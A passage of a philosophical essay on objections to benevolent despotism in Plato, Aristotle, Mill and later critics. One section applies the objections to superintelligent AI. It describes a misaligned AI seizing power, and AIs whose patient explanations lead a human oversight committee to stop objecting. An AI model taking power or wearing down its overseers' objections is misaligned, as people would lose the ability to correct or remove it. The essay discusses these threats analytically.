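# Arguments Against Good Despotism from Plato to Mill, and Their Bearing on Benevolent Rule with AI

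## What a good despot is supposed to be

A good despot is a ruler with absolute power who has both the knowledge and the will to use it for the welfare of the people. The figure is mostly hypothetical, and philosophers use it to ask what, if anything, would be wrong with absolute rule if the ruler were not cruel, greedy or stupid. John Stuart Mill opened a chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) by attacking a saying he thought might be as old as British freedom, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be ensured. He thought the saying was badly wrong about what good government is.

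Examples of bad despots, such as Nero, Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, don't refute the saying, because it is only about what would follow if a good despot could be ensured. Someone who accepts it can agree that despotism is dreadful under a bad ruler. Mill saw this. He thought that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse there are ninety-nine who only create them, but he put the remark in brackets and moved on. The word "ensured" also removes doubt about whether the present ruler is good and, on a generous reading, whether his heir will be.

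The hypothetical case also matters in practice. If the only problem with good despots is that they are rare, the objection to them weakens as methods of choosing, educating and informing rulers improve, and it would disappear if someone learned to produce good despots on demand. An objection that doesn't depend on rarity would still hold however much those methods improved.

### Despotism and paternalism

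The Greek *despotes* was the master of a household and its slaves. The word entered political argument late, and Bertrand Binoche, in *Despotism*, credits Montesquieu with turning it from a term of abuse into a concept. *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) describes despotism as the rule of one man who, without law, directs everything by his will and caprices and keeps his subjects in line through fear. Binoche points out that this description is selective. Montesquieu drew on travellers' accounts of Asian rulers whom subjects had no legal means of resisting, but such a ruler can follow reason as easily as caprice, and can reward the deserving and punish the guilty immediately because no privileged body stands in the way. Montesquieu included only the caprice in his definition, which makes a good despot close to a contradiction in terms without any argument that one is impossible.

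Despotism is more usefully defined by the ruler's position than by his conduct. It is rule by a person or body whose power over collective affairs the ruled cannot legally check, share or remove. A party, a junta or a board can be a despot, as a king can. A despot's subjects may still bring him down by rioting, as any ruler's may, but they have no recognised way to overrule or dismiss him. A ruler who lets people marry, trade and worship as they like is still a despot if he holds this kind of power over war, taxes and law.

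Mill used a more loaded definition. By a good despotism he meant a government whose officers do not actively oppress anyone, so far as the despot can prevent it, but which manages all the people's collective interests, does all their thinking about those interests, and forms their minds to accept this. The last part is a prediction about how such rule affects the governed, and a defender of good despotism may fairly ask Mill to prove it rather than include it in the definition.

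The word "despotism" also has a bad history. *Oriental Despotism* surveys the European idea that such rule belongs to Asia, from Greek thought through Montesquieu, Hegel and Marx to Wittfogel in the twentieth century, and finds that the idea rested on a Eurocentric preconception from the beginning. Mill shared that preconception and wrote of Greece and Rome relapsing into a stagnant "Oriental state", but the neutral definition doesn't depend on it.

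Paternalism is a neighbouring idea that people often confuse with despotism. It means interfering with people for their own good, as the one who interferes judges it. The word comes from the Latin for father, and Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, located the controversy in the mixture of a benevolent end with coercive means. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

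- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X acts without Y's consent;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its only purpose is the riders' own safety. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill rejected paternalism towards members of any "civilized community", arguing that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him. Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012) sets this passage beside Dworkin's definition of paternalism.

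Paternalism and despotism can exist without each other. Elected parliaments pass helmet laws, and a despot could leave every private choice alone while still deciding by himself on war, taxes and schools. Much of what he did would then fail Dworkin's third condition, because he would be restraining some people for the sake of others. The principle in *On Liberty* limits what any government may do to a person but doesn't settle who should govern, so Mill needed a separate argument for that.

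### Goodwill, knowledge and power

Mill began by showing that a "good despot" needs much more than the kind heart the phrase suggests. The ruler must know, correctly and in some detail, how every branch of the administration is working in every district, and must find time in the day to attend to all of it. Failing that, he must be able to pick out from the mass of his subjects a large number of honest and able officials who can work under supervision, and the few who can work without it and supervise the rest. A good despot must therefore be an "all-seeing" monarch. Mill noted that this was a large concession, but made it for the sake of argument, and granted good laws, sound justice, light taxes and the best people in every important post.

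A ruler's goodness in this sense has three parts. Goodwill is wanting the ruled to fare well. Knowledge is understanding what would make them fare well and what is actually happening to them. Power is the ability to make them fare well despite resistance. Someone can have any of these without the others, and the well-known accounts differ in which ones they assume the ruler has. Mill's imaginary despot has all three in full. Montesquieu's despot has only power, and barely that. As Binoche describes him, he hands all his authority to a vizier so that he can enjoy himself, and each officer below the vizier then wields it in the same unchecked way. Plato's philosopher-king starts from knowledge. Plato counted on natural gifts and long training to supply devotion to the city, and left it largely to chance whether a philosopher would ever hold power. Admirers of eighteenth-century monarchs such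 as Frederick II of Prussia took the ruler's power for granted and praised his goodwill, but left open how much one man in a palace could know.

### Three objections

The *reliability argument* is that good despots are rare, badly informed, corruptible or followed by bad ones. For example, an elderly woman might give her son control of her savings, after which only he sees the statements. He may be honest, but if he weren't, nobody else would find out, and if he dies, control passes to a daughter-in-law she has never trusted.

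The *capacity argument* is that people who have everything decided for them lose, or never gain, the powers of thought, feeling and action. Suppose a competent guardian manages a grown man's whole life, picking his flat, paying his bills, and finding him a doctor and a job. After twenty years the man has never compared two rents or said no to an employer. He couldn't do these things now, and he has stopped being curious about them. This happened without any mistake by the guardian, because the better the guardian managed things, the fewer occasions the man had to learn.

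According to the *status argument*, being subject to another's unchecked will is a wrong or a loss of freedom, however well the other behaves. One of Dworkin's puzzle cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits it closely. A father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to another child, to be used in the first child's best interests. Dworkin doubts that this is paternalism, since the first child has no legal claim on the money and nobody seems to have interfered with that child's liberty. On the status argument, the first child is still wronged or made less free, even if the sibling spends every penny wisely, because the child must ask for money, can't insist on getting it, and depends on the sibling's continuing good opinion.

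All three objections appear within a few pages of Mill's chapter and are easy to confuse. His point about the ninety-nine bad despots belongs to the first, and his question about what sort of human beings can form under such a regime belongs to the second. He raises the third when he imagines a lenient despot who allows a free press and elected councils, and remarks that the citizens would still be "legally slaves", though of a prudent or indulgent master.

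We can separate the arguments by imagining a ruler who is fully informed, incorruptible, certain to have an equally good successor, and known by everyone to be so. The reliability argument doesn't apply to this ruler, because every version of it cites some way in which the ruler might fail. The guardian and the sibling already had no failings, but the man is still helpless because someone else decides for him, and the heir is still dependent because someone else holds the money. Better decisions wouldn't change either fact.

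The capacity argument is the less secure of the two remaining arguments. A perfect guardian would notice the man's decline and, if he counted it as a harm, would start handing decisions back. A defender of the good despot can say the same about a ruler and a whole people. Mill answered that a ruler who does this has to that extent stopped being a despot. How far his answer succeeds depends on whether people can develop by practising on decisions that someone else may take back at any moment. The status argument avoids this difficulty because the ruler still has the power to take those decisions back. But its opponents can ask what harm an unused power does to anyone.

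The reliability argument cannot show that anything is wrong with the ideal of a good despot. It still matters most to anyone deciding whether to give power to an actual candidate, because no actual candidate is guaranteed to be good.

### What counts as a loss

Whether the man with the guardian is worse off depends partly on what welfare is. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three kinds. Hedonists hold that it consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For them, losing a capacity matters only if it leads to later losses, which a good enough guardian prevents. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. They often give extra weight to desires about life as a whole, or to those the person would still have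 if fully informed. On this view, the man has lost something if he wants to run his own life, and perhaps nothing if he does not. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. Some include autonomy, meaning the informed and reflective living of one's own life, while perfectionists include whatever perfects human nature. Either way, losing the capacity can in itself make the man worse off, even if no misfortune follows.

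Desire theories face a difficulty here, because a ruler can shape what his subjects want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised from early childhood to be a monk. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of either life. He gets what he wants, but his life might have gone better outside. The contented subjects in Mill's definition are much like him, since their government has formed their minds to accept their position.

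The status argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A person can believe that the guardian knows best and that the man's welfare is as high as it could be, and still think nobody had the right to manage him. But some would count the status itself as part of a good life. Dworkin notes that if a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent, whether interference left that person better off is no longer a purely factual question.

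### A ruler with an AI, and an AI that rules

No king could have the "superhuman mental activity" that Mill imagined in a good despot. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, would have it, along with much of the knowledge that Mill granted for the sake of argument. A person or small group could rule by commanding an obedient AI, or the AI itself could rule. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes hostile versions of both, each beginning when humanity develops superhuman AI. In the first, a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for that group. In the second, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers did not intend, and it seizes power for itself.

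The goodwill of a human ruler who commands AI has to come from that person's own character, however well informed the AI makes them, while an AI ruler's goodwill has to come from its training. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. It bases this partly on the view that current models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people, but adds that heavier training for economic output could make later models less nice.

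Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that once AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, humans should let them make most high-stakes decisions (a "handoff"). One reply in the paper to the worry that this would disenfranchise people is that, on a number of plausible views, only the quality of the decisions matters, not who makes them. On such a view, the subjects of a perfect despot lack nothing. But a handoff is not automatically despotism. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to electing representatives, and the comparison holds as long as people can legally take the decisions back.

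The two kinds of ruler can also be hard to tell apart. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft essay that borrows its examples from the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AIs in a position to do them grave harm if the AIs chose to. They hand off decisions when the AIs in practice decide, even if a human still signs. In the essay's main example, an army of superintelligences must obey a human Oversight Committee. The AIs negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection because every earlier objection ended with the AIs patiently explaining why it was mistaken. The committee still has legal authority, but the AIs make the decisions. The two handoffs correspond to the two objections that apply even to a perfect ruler. Handing off trust exposes people to a power that could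 harm them, even if it never does, which is the wrong described in the status argument. Handing off decisions deprives people of practice in deciding, so the capacity argument applies to the committee as much as to the public.

### Main figures

- Plato, *Republic* (about 375 BC): philosophers should rule because they know what is good.
- Aristotle, *Politics* (fourth century BC): citizens should share in ruling, with a possible exception for someone of outstanding virtue.
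- Montesquieu, *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748): despotism is a distinct form of government, and the worst.
- Denis Diderot, writings of the 1770s: arbitrary rule is bad even under a just and enlightened prince.
- Immanuel Kant, "Theory and Practice" (1793): a paternal government is the greatest despotism conceivable.
- Alexis de Tocqueville, *Democracy in America*, second volume (1840): democracies may drift into a mild, protective despotism.
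- John Stuart Mill, *On Liberty* (1859) and *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861): even perfect administration by a despot leaves the people passive.
- Philip Pettit, *Republicanism* (1997): freedom is the absence of a master, including a kind one.
- David Estlund, *Democratic Authority* (2008): knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to rule.

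## Plato and Aristotle on rule by the wise

Plato gave the first full defence of the good despot, and he expected people to laugh at it. In the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates looks for the smallest change that would turn an existing city into a well-governed one. He concludes that philosophers must become kings, or kings must take up philosophy seriously. Until then, he tells Glaucon, neither cities nor the human race will have rest from their troubles. Philosopher-kings are entitled to rule because they know what is good, not because of birth, wealth or election. Women can qualify, and the ruled have no legal way to remove a ruler they dislike.

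### Ruling as a skill

Plato never sets out the whole argument in one place, but it has four steps:

1. Ruling is a skill, as medicine and navigation are, so some people know how to do it and most do not.
2. A skill seeks the good of whatever it works on.
3. Only a few people can master the skill of ruling.
4. Those few should therefore rule, and everyone else should let them.

The claim that a skill serves its object comes from Book I of Plato's *Republic*. Thrasymachus holds that justice is whatever benefits the stronger, which in practice means the rulers. In reply, Socrates gets him to agree that a doctor, strictly speaking, is a healer of the sick and not a maker of money. Socrates concludes that a doctor as such looks to the good of the patient, a pilot to the good of the sailors, and a ruler to the good of the ruled. Thrasymachus replies that Socrates can't tell a shepherd from his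 sheep, since shepherds fatten their flocks for their masters and themselves. Socrates answers that a shepherd who thinks about dinner or the market is acting as a diner or a trader. He treats earning a living as a separate skill, which doctors and shepherds practise alongside their own.

In this reply, Socrates explains what ruling is for, but he doesn't show that a person with the skill will use it for that purpose. Earlier in Book I, he said that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at giving it to someone unnoticed. A person can know medicine without wishing patients well, so Plato has to explain the ruler's goodwill in some other way.

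Plato's *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), a later dialogue, contains the clearest argument that few people can master the skill of ruling. The main speaker, a visitor from Elea, asks whether even fifty men in a city of a thousand could master it. His young companion replies that such a city could never produce that many first-rate draughts players, let alone that many kings.

The most famous support for the conclusion is the ship in Book VI of the *Republic*. Adeimantus, Glaucon's brother, objects that people who spend too long on philosophy mostly turn into cranks or rascals, and that even the best of them become useless to their cities. Socrates agrees, but blames the cities. He describes a shipmaster who is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned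 to steer. They insist that steering can't be taught, and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can. They drug the shipmaster, raid the stores, and praise whoever is cleverest at getting control of him as a master navigator. They call the man who has studied the seasons, stars and winds a useless stargazer. The shipmaster stands for the people and the sailors for the politicians. Socrates is arguing that winning power and using it well take different abilities, and that a city which rewards the first will overlook the second.

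Passengers choose where to go, and a pilot's skill lies in getting them there, which weakens Plato's analogy between navigation and ruling. Renford Bambrough, a Cambridge philosopher, objected in the 1950s that much of politics is a dispute about the destination, which skill in navigation cannot settle. Plato would reply that his philosophers know the destination too, because they know what is good. But neither medicine nor navigation involves that kind of knowledge, so they no longer support his case, and he needs a separate argument that anyone can know what is good.

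In the two images, the people also keep more power than Plato may have intended. The Greek word for the shipmaster usually means the ship's owner, and an owner who hires a pilot can dismiss him at the next port. Socrates adds that the sick must go to the doctor's door, and those who need governing to the door of someone who knows how to govern. But a patient is free to leave the doctor, while a despot's subjects can't leave him. Even if the argument shows that we'd be wise to seek out an expert ruler, it doesn't show that we should give him power we can't take back.

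### Keeping the rulers honest

Plato thought philosophers could be trusted with power partly because of their temperament. In Book VI, he compares desire to a stream. When it runs strongly into one channel, less is left for the others, so a person in love with learning won't be greedy. In Book III, he also has the city test its future guardians from childhood. It gives them tasks that might make them forget their conviction that they must do what is best for the city, or let someone talk them out of it. It also exposes them to pain, fear and pleasure, and it rejects anyone who gives way.

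The training in Book VII takes most of a lifetime. Selected students study mathematics until they are thirty and spend the next five years on dialectic, the method of philosophical argument. They then hold military commands and junior offices for fifteen years, so that they have as much experience as other people. Those who have succeeded at every stage turn to the good itself only at fifty. After that, they give most of their time to philosophy and take turns at ruling, which they regard as a duty rather than a prize.

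The rulers and their soldiers must also be poor. They may own nothing beyond necessities, and anyone may enter their houses and storerooms. They eat together like soldiers on campaign, on rations that leave nothing over at the end of the year, and they alone in the city may not touch gold or silver. Socrates compares guardians who harm citizens to sheepdogs that have turned into wolves. Glaucon is confident that education will prevent this, but Socrates will not say for certain that theirs is the right education, so he also wants the ban on property. He warns that if the guardians acquire land and money of their own, they will turn from the citizens' helpers into their enemies and masters (*despotai*). Adeimantus complains that such guardians won't be very happy, and Socrates answers that the aim was the happiness of the whole city and not of one class.

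These precautions respond to the reliability argument, but the rulers themselves administer all of them. They run the tests, choose their successors and police the ban on property. Plato didn't think the arrangement would last forever. In Book VIII the rulers eventually miscalculate in breeding the next generation, and worse people come to power. The ruling class then divides up the land and houses and enslaves the citizens it used to protect. No one outside that class has any legal means of stopping it.

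### Whose reason should rule

Plato comes closest to answering whether the subjects would lack anything if the safeguards held in Book IX of the *Republic* (590c–d). Socrates has just compared the soul to three creatures living in one skin: a many-headed beast for the appetites, a lion for spirit and anger, and a human being for reason. He says that in some people reason, the best part, is naturally weak and can only serve the beasts and learn how to flatter them. Such a person, he concludes, ought to be the slave of the best man, in whom reason rules.

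Plato distinguishes this from Thrasymachus's view that rulers exploit the ruled. He says the subject should obey for his own benefit, because everyone is better off under the government of reason, "preferably indwelling and his own, but in default of that imposed from without". He adds that having the same guide will make people as alike and as friendly as they can be.

On one reading, the manual worker can't govern himself, so the philosopher governs him for life. The passage describes the worker's reason as weak by nature, and nothing in the *Republic* suggests that he will ever become able to govern himself. Shorey thought this idea might be a source of Aristotle's theory that some people are slaves by nature.

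On the other reading, outside rule is a means to self-rule. Plato's Socrates next says that we control children only until we have set up a kind of constitutional government inside them, and then we let them go. He says that law has the same purpose and is the ally of everyone in the city. Kamtekar and Singpurwalla emphasize this comparison in *Law in Plato's Late Politics*, arguing that law aims to nurture the citizens' own reason indirectly, by structuring their education.

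The text supports both readings, but for different people. Children are on their way to self-rule, while the worker with weak reason is not.

Plato offers no test for telling whether an adult is naturally dependent. This matters because reason can be weak from lack of use as well as by nature. The man in the earlier example would look naturally dependent to anyone who met him after his guardian had run his life for twenty years.

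On either reading, Plato ranks rule by a person's own reason above rule by another's, so even perfect rule from outside is second best. But self-rule here means order within the soul, and Plato saw no difficulty in a person governing his own appetites while having no say in the city's affairs.

Plato did want the subjects to agree to be ruled. In Book IV, he writes that a city has the virtue of soberness when rulers and ruled agree on who ought to rule. But part of this agreement rests on what Socrates calls a noble lie, a story that god mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Glaucon doubts that the first generation will believe it but thinks their descendants will. This is close to Mill's later definition of a good despotism, which includes forming people's minds to accept despotic rule.

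### Law as second best

Before Plato gave law a larger role, he took the case for expert rule further. The visitor in the *Statesman* argues that knowledge alone makes someone a true ruler, whether he rules with laws or without them, over willing subjects or unwilling ones. He compares the ruler to a doctor, but the patient is no longer free to walk away. We call people doctors whether they cut and burn us with our consent or against it, provided they make us healthier. The visitor says the ruler may even kill or banish citizens, if he acts with knowledge and justice and leaves the city better than it was. A patient whom a competent doctor forces to do the better thing can complain of anything except bad medicine, and the same goes for a people and its ruler.

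The visitor's young interlocutor, also named Socrates, agrees with nearly all of this but finds government without laws hard to accept. The visitor replies that law is like a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when something better turns up. People and situations differ too much for any simple rule to fit them all. A trainer with a large class prescribes the same exercises for everyone because he can't tailor them to each person. A doctor going abroad leaves written instructions, but if he comes home early and finds the patient needs something else, it would be absurd to hold him to what he wrote.

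He then imagines a people who suspect doctors of taking bribes to kill patients and captains of marooning passengers. So an assembly in which anyone may speak votes on rules for treating the sick and sailing ships, and writes them down. Officials chosen by lot apply the rules for a year and then stand trial for any departure from them. Anyone who investigates medicine or navigation beyond the written rules faces a charge of corrupting the young, which plainly alludes to the trial of Plato's teacher Socrates. The young man agrees that this would destroy every skill and make life unbearable.

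Plato's visitor then argues that holding rigidly to the rules would do less harm than letting an official with no knowledge break them for profit or to do a friend a favour. The laws at least rest on long experience and on advisers who persuaded the people to adopt them. A city without an expert ruler should therefore follow its laws without exception. Cities usually lack such a ruler, because they don't produce kings the way hives produce a ruler whom everyone can recognise at birth as superior in body and mind. People who hope for a benevolent superintelligence are in effect hoping to build a ruler of this kind. The visitor says that people distrust absolute power because they don't believe anyone could deserve it, but that they would welcome the right man if he appeared.

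Scholars disagree about how much respect for law this shows. Kamtekar and Singpurwalla think that consultation, experience and persuasion across differences serve as a community's counterpart to expert knowledge, which would explain why even laws made by non-experts deserve obedience. *Contemporary Politikoi and Other Sophists in Plato's Political Dialogues* argues instead that Plato endorses no existing code and only tells cities without knowledge not to pretend they have it. On this reading, the laws worth having would be a careful reconstruction of what an expert would prescribe, which Plato attempted in his last dialogue, the *Laws*.

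This disagreement rests on a more basic one about what law is for. Sørensen, in *Political Office and the Rule of Law in Plato's Statesman*, argues that the young man speaks for the ordinary Greek view, on which laws and limited offices exist to prevent tyranny. Greeks feared that absolute power would corrupt its holder, but they also thought that living under a man who could do as he liked to anyone put free people in the position of slaves. Plato replaces this view with the idea that law approximates expert rule. On his view, law is unnecessary once a real expert rules, but someone who values law as protection from a master has a reason to keep it even then. The visitor addresses only the fear that the ruler will turn out badly, and never answers the objection to having a master at all.

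Plato offers useful advice to anyone who has that fear. He ranks kingship first and democracy last among the ordinary constitutions when all of them obey the law, and reverses the order when none does, because democracy divides power among small offices and so can do neither much good nor much harm.

### Doctors who explain, and the fall of Persia

In the *Laws*, Plato no longer looks for a philosopher to put in charge. His main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, designs a legal code for Magnesia, a new colony on Crete. In Book IX the Athenian says that even a person who understood that the common good comes first could not keep to that principle if he had absolute power and answered to nobody. Human nature would drive him to take more than his share. Kant rejected philosopher-kings for a similar reason. He thought that possessing power corrupts the free judgement of reason.

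The Athenian allows one exception. If by divine favour someone were born who could withstand this, that person would need no laws, since no law is superior to knowledge. The passage is the reliability argument in its plainest form. Plato keeps the ideal of the *Republic* but thinks less of the candidates for rule. In Magnesia, as Kamtekar and Singpurwalla point out, every citizen belongs to the assembly and can stand for office, though a large population of slaves and resident foreigners can do neither.

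Other parts of the dialogue concern how rulers treat the people they rule. In Book IV the Athenian contrasts two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors mostly treat other slaves. They neither give nor listen to explanations, prescribe whatever experience suggests with the confidence of a tyrant, and hurry off to the next patient. A free doctor treating free people asks the patient and his friends about the illness, learns from them, and teaches the patient what he can. He prescribes nothing until the patient consents. The Athenian thinks a lawgiver should work like the free doctor, so he begins his laws with preambles that explain and recommend them.

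This doctor differs from the one in the *Statesman*, who could force his patients without wronging them. In Book IX of the *Laws*, the Athenian returns to him and imagines the slave doctor laughing at him as a fool who is educating his patient instead of curing him, as if the patient wanted to become a doctor rather than get well. The slave doctor's objection is a fair statement of the case for a good despot. If health is all the patient wants, explanation is worth having only when it helps the cure. The Athenian thinks explanation matters more than that, because the laws aim at virtue, which includes sound judgement of one's own.

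The preamble on impiety argues at length that the gods exist, while the one on hunting simply praises some methods as brave and dismisses others as lazy. Kamtekar and Singpurwalla argue that even praise of this sort trains judgement, because citizens learn from it what a law is for and so can choose well among the options the law leaves open. The law permits any hunting of land animals by day, for example, but a citizen who has absorbed the preamble will choose to chase them on foot. This consent is still weaker than the free patient's, because a citizen whom the preamble fails to persuade must obey or be punished.

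In Book III, the Athenian uses Persia as his historical example. Under Cyrus, he says, the Persians kept a balance between subjection and freedom. Rulers shared freedom with their subjects, soldiers felt friendly towards their commanders, and the king let anyone with good advice speak openly. But Cyrus left his sons to be raised by the women and eunuchs of the court, who never contradicted them. One son killed the other and then lost the empire. Darius, who had not grown up in a palace, restored it, but he gave his son Xerxes the same kind of upbringing as Cyrus's sons. The kings took too much freedom from the people, which destroyed friendship and common feeling in the state. When they needed their subjects to fight, huge numbers of men were available but had no will to do it, so the kings had to hire foreigners.

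Plato's account of Persia is poor historical evidence, since the Athenian admits to guessing about Cyrus and the story suited Greek prejudices about Asia. It also combines two arguments. The badly raised heirs support the reliability argument, while the soldiers who won't fight suggest something closer to the capacity argument, that people with no share in a state stop caring what happens to it. Plato doesn't separate the two, since his Persian kings were both bad and absolute. He also balances the example of Persia with that of Athens, which he thought too much freedom had ruined.

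### Aristotle on judgement, the many and the law

Aristotle spent about twenty years in Plato's school, and much of Book III of his *Politics* reads as a reply to Plato. In chapter 4 he asks whether a good citizen and a good man have the same virtue. He says that ruler and ruled share courage, justice and moderation, though in different forms, but that practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do, belongs only to the ruler. In their role as subjects, the ruled need only true opinion. Aristotle compares them to a flute maker, and the ruler to the player who uses the flutes.

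In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people acquire practical wisdom through experience of particular situations, which is why a boy can be a good mathematician but not a wise adviser. This creates a difficulty for good despotism. A permanent subject never acts on his own judgement about war and taxes, so he never becomes wise about them, even if a wise ruler has given him all the right opinions. Aristotle's citizens avoid this by ruling and obeying in turn, and he quotes with approval the saying that nobody can command well who has not first obeyed.

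Aristotle didn't turn this into an objection to kingship. He recognised practical wisdom about one's own life and household as well as about the city, and people could still exercise the first two kinds under a despot who left private life alone. The objection therefore shows a serious loss only if judging public affairs is an important part of a good human life, or if private practical wisdom declines without it. Aristotle believed the former. He called human beings political animals by nature, with speech that lets them argue about justice.

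In chapter 11, Aristotle answers the claim that only a few can judge well. He says that people who are individually unremarkable may judge better together than the few best, just as a dinner to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. Each person brings some virtue and good sense. The many are also better judges of music and poetry, because different people notice different parts. The argument works only if people notice different things. A crowd that shares the same prejudice doesn't judge better because it is large, and Aristotle says that the reasoning won't hold for every multitude. He uses it to justify letting ordinary citizens elect officials and hold them to account, but he keeps them out of the highest offices.

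Aristotle also answers the analogy between ruling and a skill. Plato would say that only a doctor can judge a doctor, but Aristotle replies that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Subjects likewise live with a ruler's decisions, which gives them knowledge that even a brilliant ruler needs. A despot could, however, learn what they know by listening carefully, without giving them any power. Modern defenders of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, face the same objection and can give the same answer.

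In chapters 15 and 16 Aristotle asks whether the best man or the best laws should rule. He reports several arguments for law, some of them as other people's views:

- Law is reason without desire, whereas appetite and anger distort the judgement of even the best men in office.
- A large body of people is harder to corrupt than one man, as a large quantity of water is harder to foul.
- A king with absolute power will want to leave it to his children, however worthless they are, and it is too much to expect that he won't.
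- One man can't oversee everything, so he must appoint others to help him. If he trusts friends who are his equals to share the work, he has conceded that equals should share in rule.

Aristotle argues that a doctor earns his fee by curing the sick and has no motive to mistreat a patient out of friendship for someone else, whereas officials often act from spite or favour. If patients suspected that their enemies had bribed the doctor, they would rather be treated by written rules. Aristotle treats this suspicion, which Plato had used to begin his satire of medicine by majority vote, as a good reason for wanting rules.

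### The man of incomparable virtue

Nearly all of this assumes a ruler who is not enormously better than other people. In chapter 17, Aristotle considers a person or family so much more virtuous than everyone else that the virtue of all the rest combined could not compare. He had raised the case in chapter 13, where he called such a person a god among men, to whom laws do not apply because he is himself a law. Aristotle thinks it would be wrong to kill or banish him, or to ask him to take turns at obeying. He concludes that the others should willingly obey him as king for life, with no limits on his power.

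Aristotle reached this conclusion through his own theory of justice. He held that offices should go to people in proportion to what they contribute to the city's purpose, which is living well. He had used this principle against the rich, who thought wealth entitled them to rule, and against democrats, who thought free birth made everyone equal in all respects. By the same principle, a person whose contribution outweighs everyone else's combined should hold all the offices.

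This result is awkward for Aristotle. He defined a citizen as someone who shares in judging and holding office, so this king's subjects are hardly citizens. He defined political rule as rule over free and equal people, so the king's rule is closer to a father's rule over his household. And if taking part in public judgement belongs to a good life, the subjects lose part of that life however well the king decides. Aristotle doesn't say what makes up for the loss. The argument that many people judge better together doesn't help him either, since he has stipulated that this man outweighs all of them combined.

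The exception shows how much Aristotle's resistance to absolute rule depended on equality. He objected to one man ruling over his equals, but had no objection in principle to rule by a sufficiently superior man. He had already argued that natural slaves have no grounds for complaint against their masters. In Book VII he adds that rulers who surpass their subjects as gods and heroes surpass men are not easily found, so citizens should take turns ruling. That was enough for a practical guide to Greek cities, but his argument still implies that people should obey a ruler who really did surpass everyone.

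### Popper's charge and Plato's defenders

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher writing in exile during the Second World War, thought that Plato had corrupted political philosophy by asking who should rule. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he pointed out that the question invites answers such as "the best" or "the wisest", which nobody can dispute but which settle nothing. Asking it also presupposes that somebody must hold unchecked power. Popper wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. By his standard, people are well governed only if they can dismiss their rulers without bloodshed.

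Popper also attacked Plato's scheme for training rulers. He argued that intellectual excellence depends on a willingness to criticise, and that an authority that picks its own successors will tend to choose people who don't criticise it. If he is right, fifty years of selection would filter out the quality that the philosopher-king most needs.

Popper's new question is a good one for anybody writing a constitution. But it assumes that rulers are likely to be bad, so it doesn't settle whether something would be wrong with a good despot. Someone who stipulates that the ruler is wise and will remain so has set that assumption aside. Popper would warn that people talk themselves into tyranny by making such stipulations, but his warning doesn't show whether anything would be wrong with a despot who did remain wise.

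Recent scholars have found more concern with the control of power in Plato than Popper did. Melissa Lane's *Of Rule and Office* (2023) traces the vocabulary of office through the *Republic*, the *Statesman* and the *Laws*, and argues that Plato adopted an old Greek expectation that rulers serve the good of the ruled. On this account, a tyrant doesn't rule at all, because his power lacks both the order and the purpose that rule requires. *Contemporary Politikoi* draws on Lane's distinction between a loose use of words like "ruler", for people who seem to be rulers, and a strict use, only for those who fulfil the role.

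This answers the accusation that Plato didn't care how rulers used their power, but it helps their subjects less. The strict use of "ruler" makes a bad ruler impossible by including service in the definition of rule, much as Montesquieu made a good despot nearly impossible by including caprice in the definition of despotism. Subjects can deny the title of ruler to a man who has stopped serving them, but they still need a way to remove him.

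Fisher (2022), in *Statecraft and Self-Government*, goes further and argues that the true statesman of the *Statesman* does not govern anything directly. He relies on a myth near the beginning of the dialogue, in which divine herdsmen looked after human beings in the age of the god Kronos. People then had no need to work and no political communities. When the gods withdrew, people had to take care of themselves. Fisher concludes from the myth that it is a mistake to expect a ruler to look after us as a herdsman would, because no human being can do so and because people who expect it treat themselves as helpless animals. On his reading, the statesman's task is to use laws to give citizens true opinions about what is just and good, and to leave the administration of the city to them.

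If Fisher is right, Plato's ideal ruler leaves the citizens plenty of practice in managing affairs, and Plato anticipated part of what Mill said about passivity. Fisher limits the claim to the *Statesman* and grants that the *Republic* may differ. Even in the *Statesman*, the citizens get their opinions about justice from a lawgiver who can change the law without their consent. Aristotle, too, thought people needed only true opinion to be ruled well, and he reserved practical wisdom for the ruler.

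## Critics of enlightened monarchy from Diderot to Tocqueville

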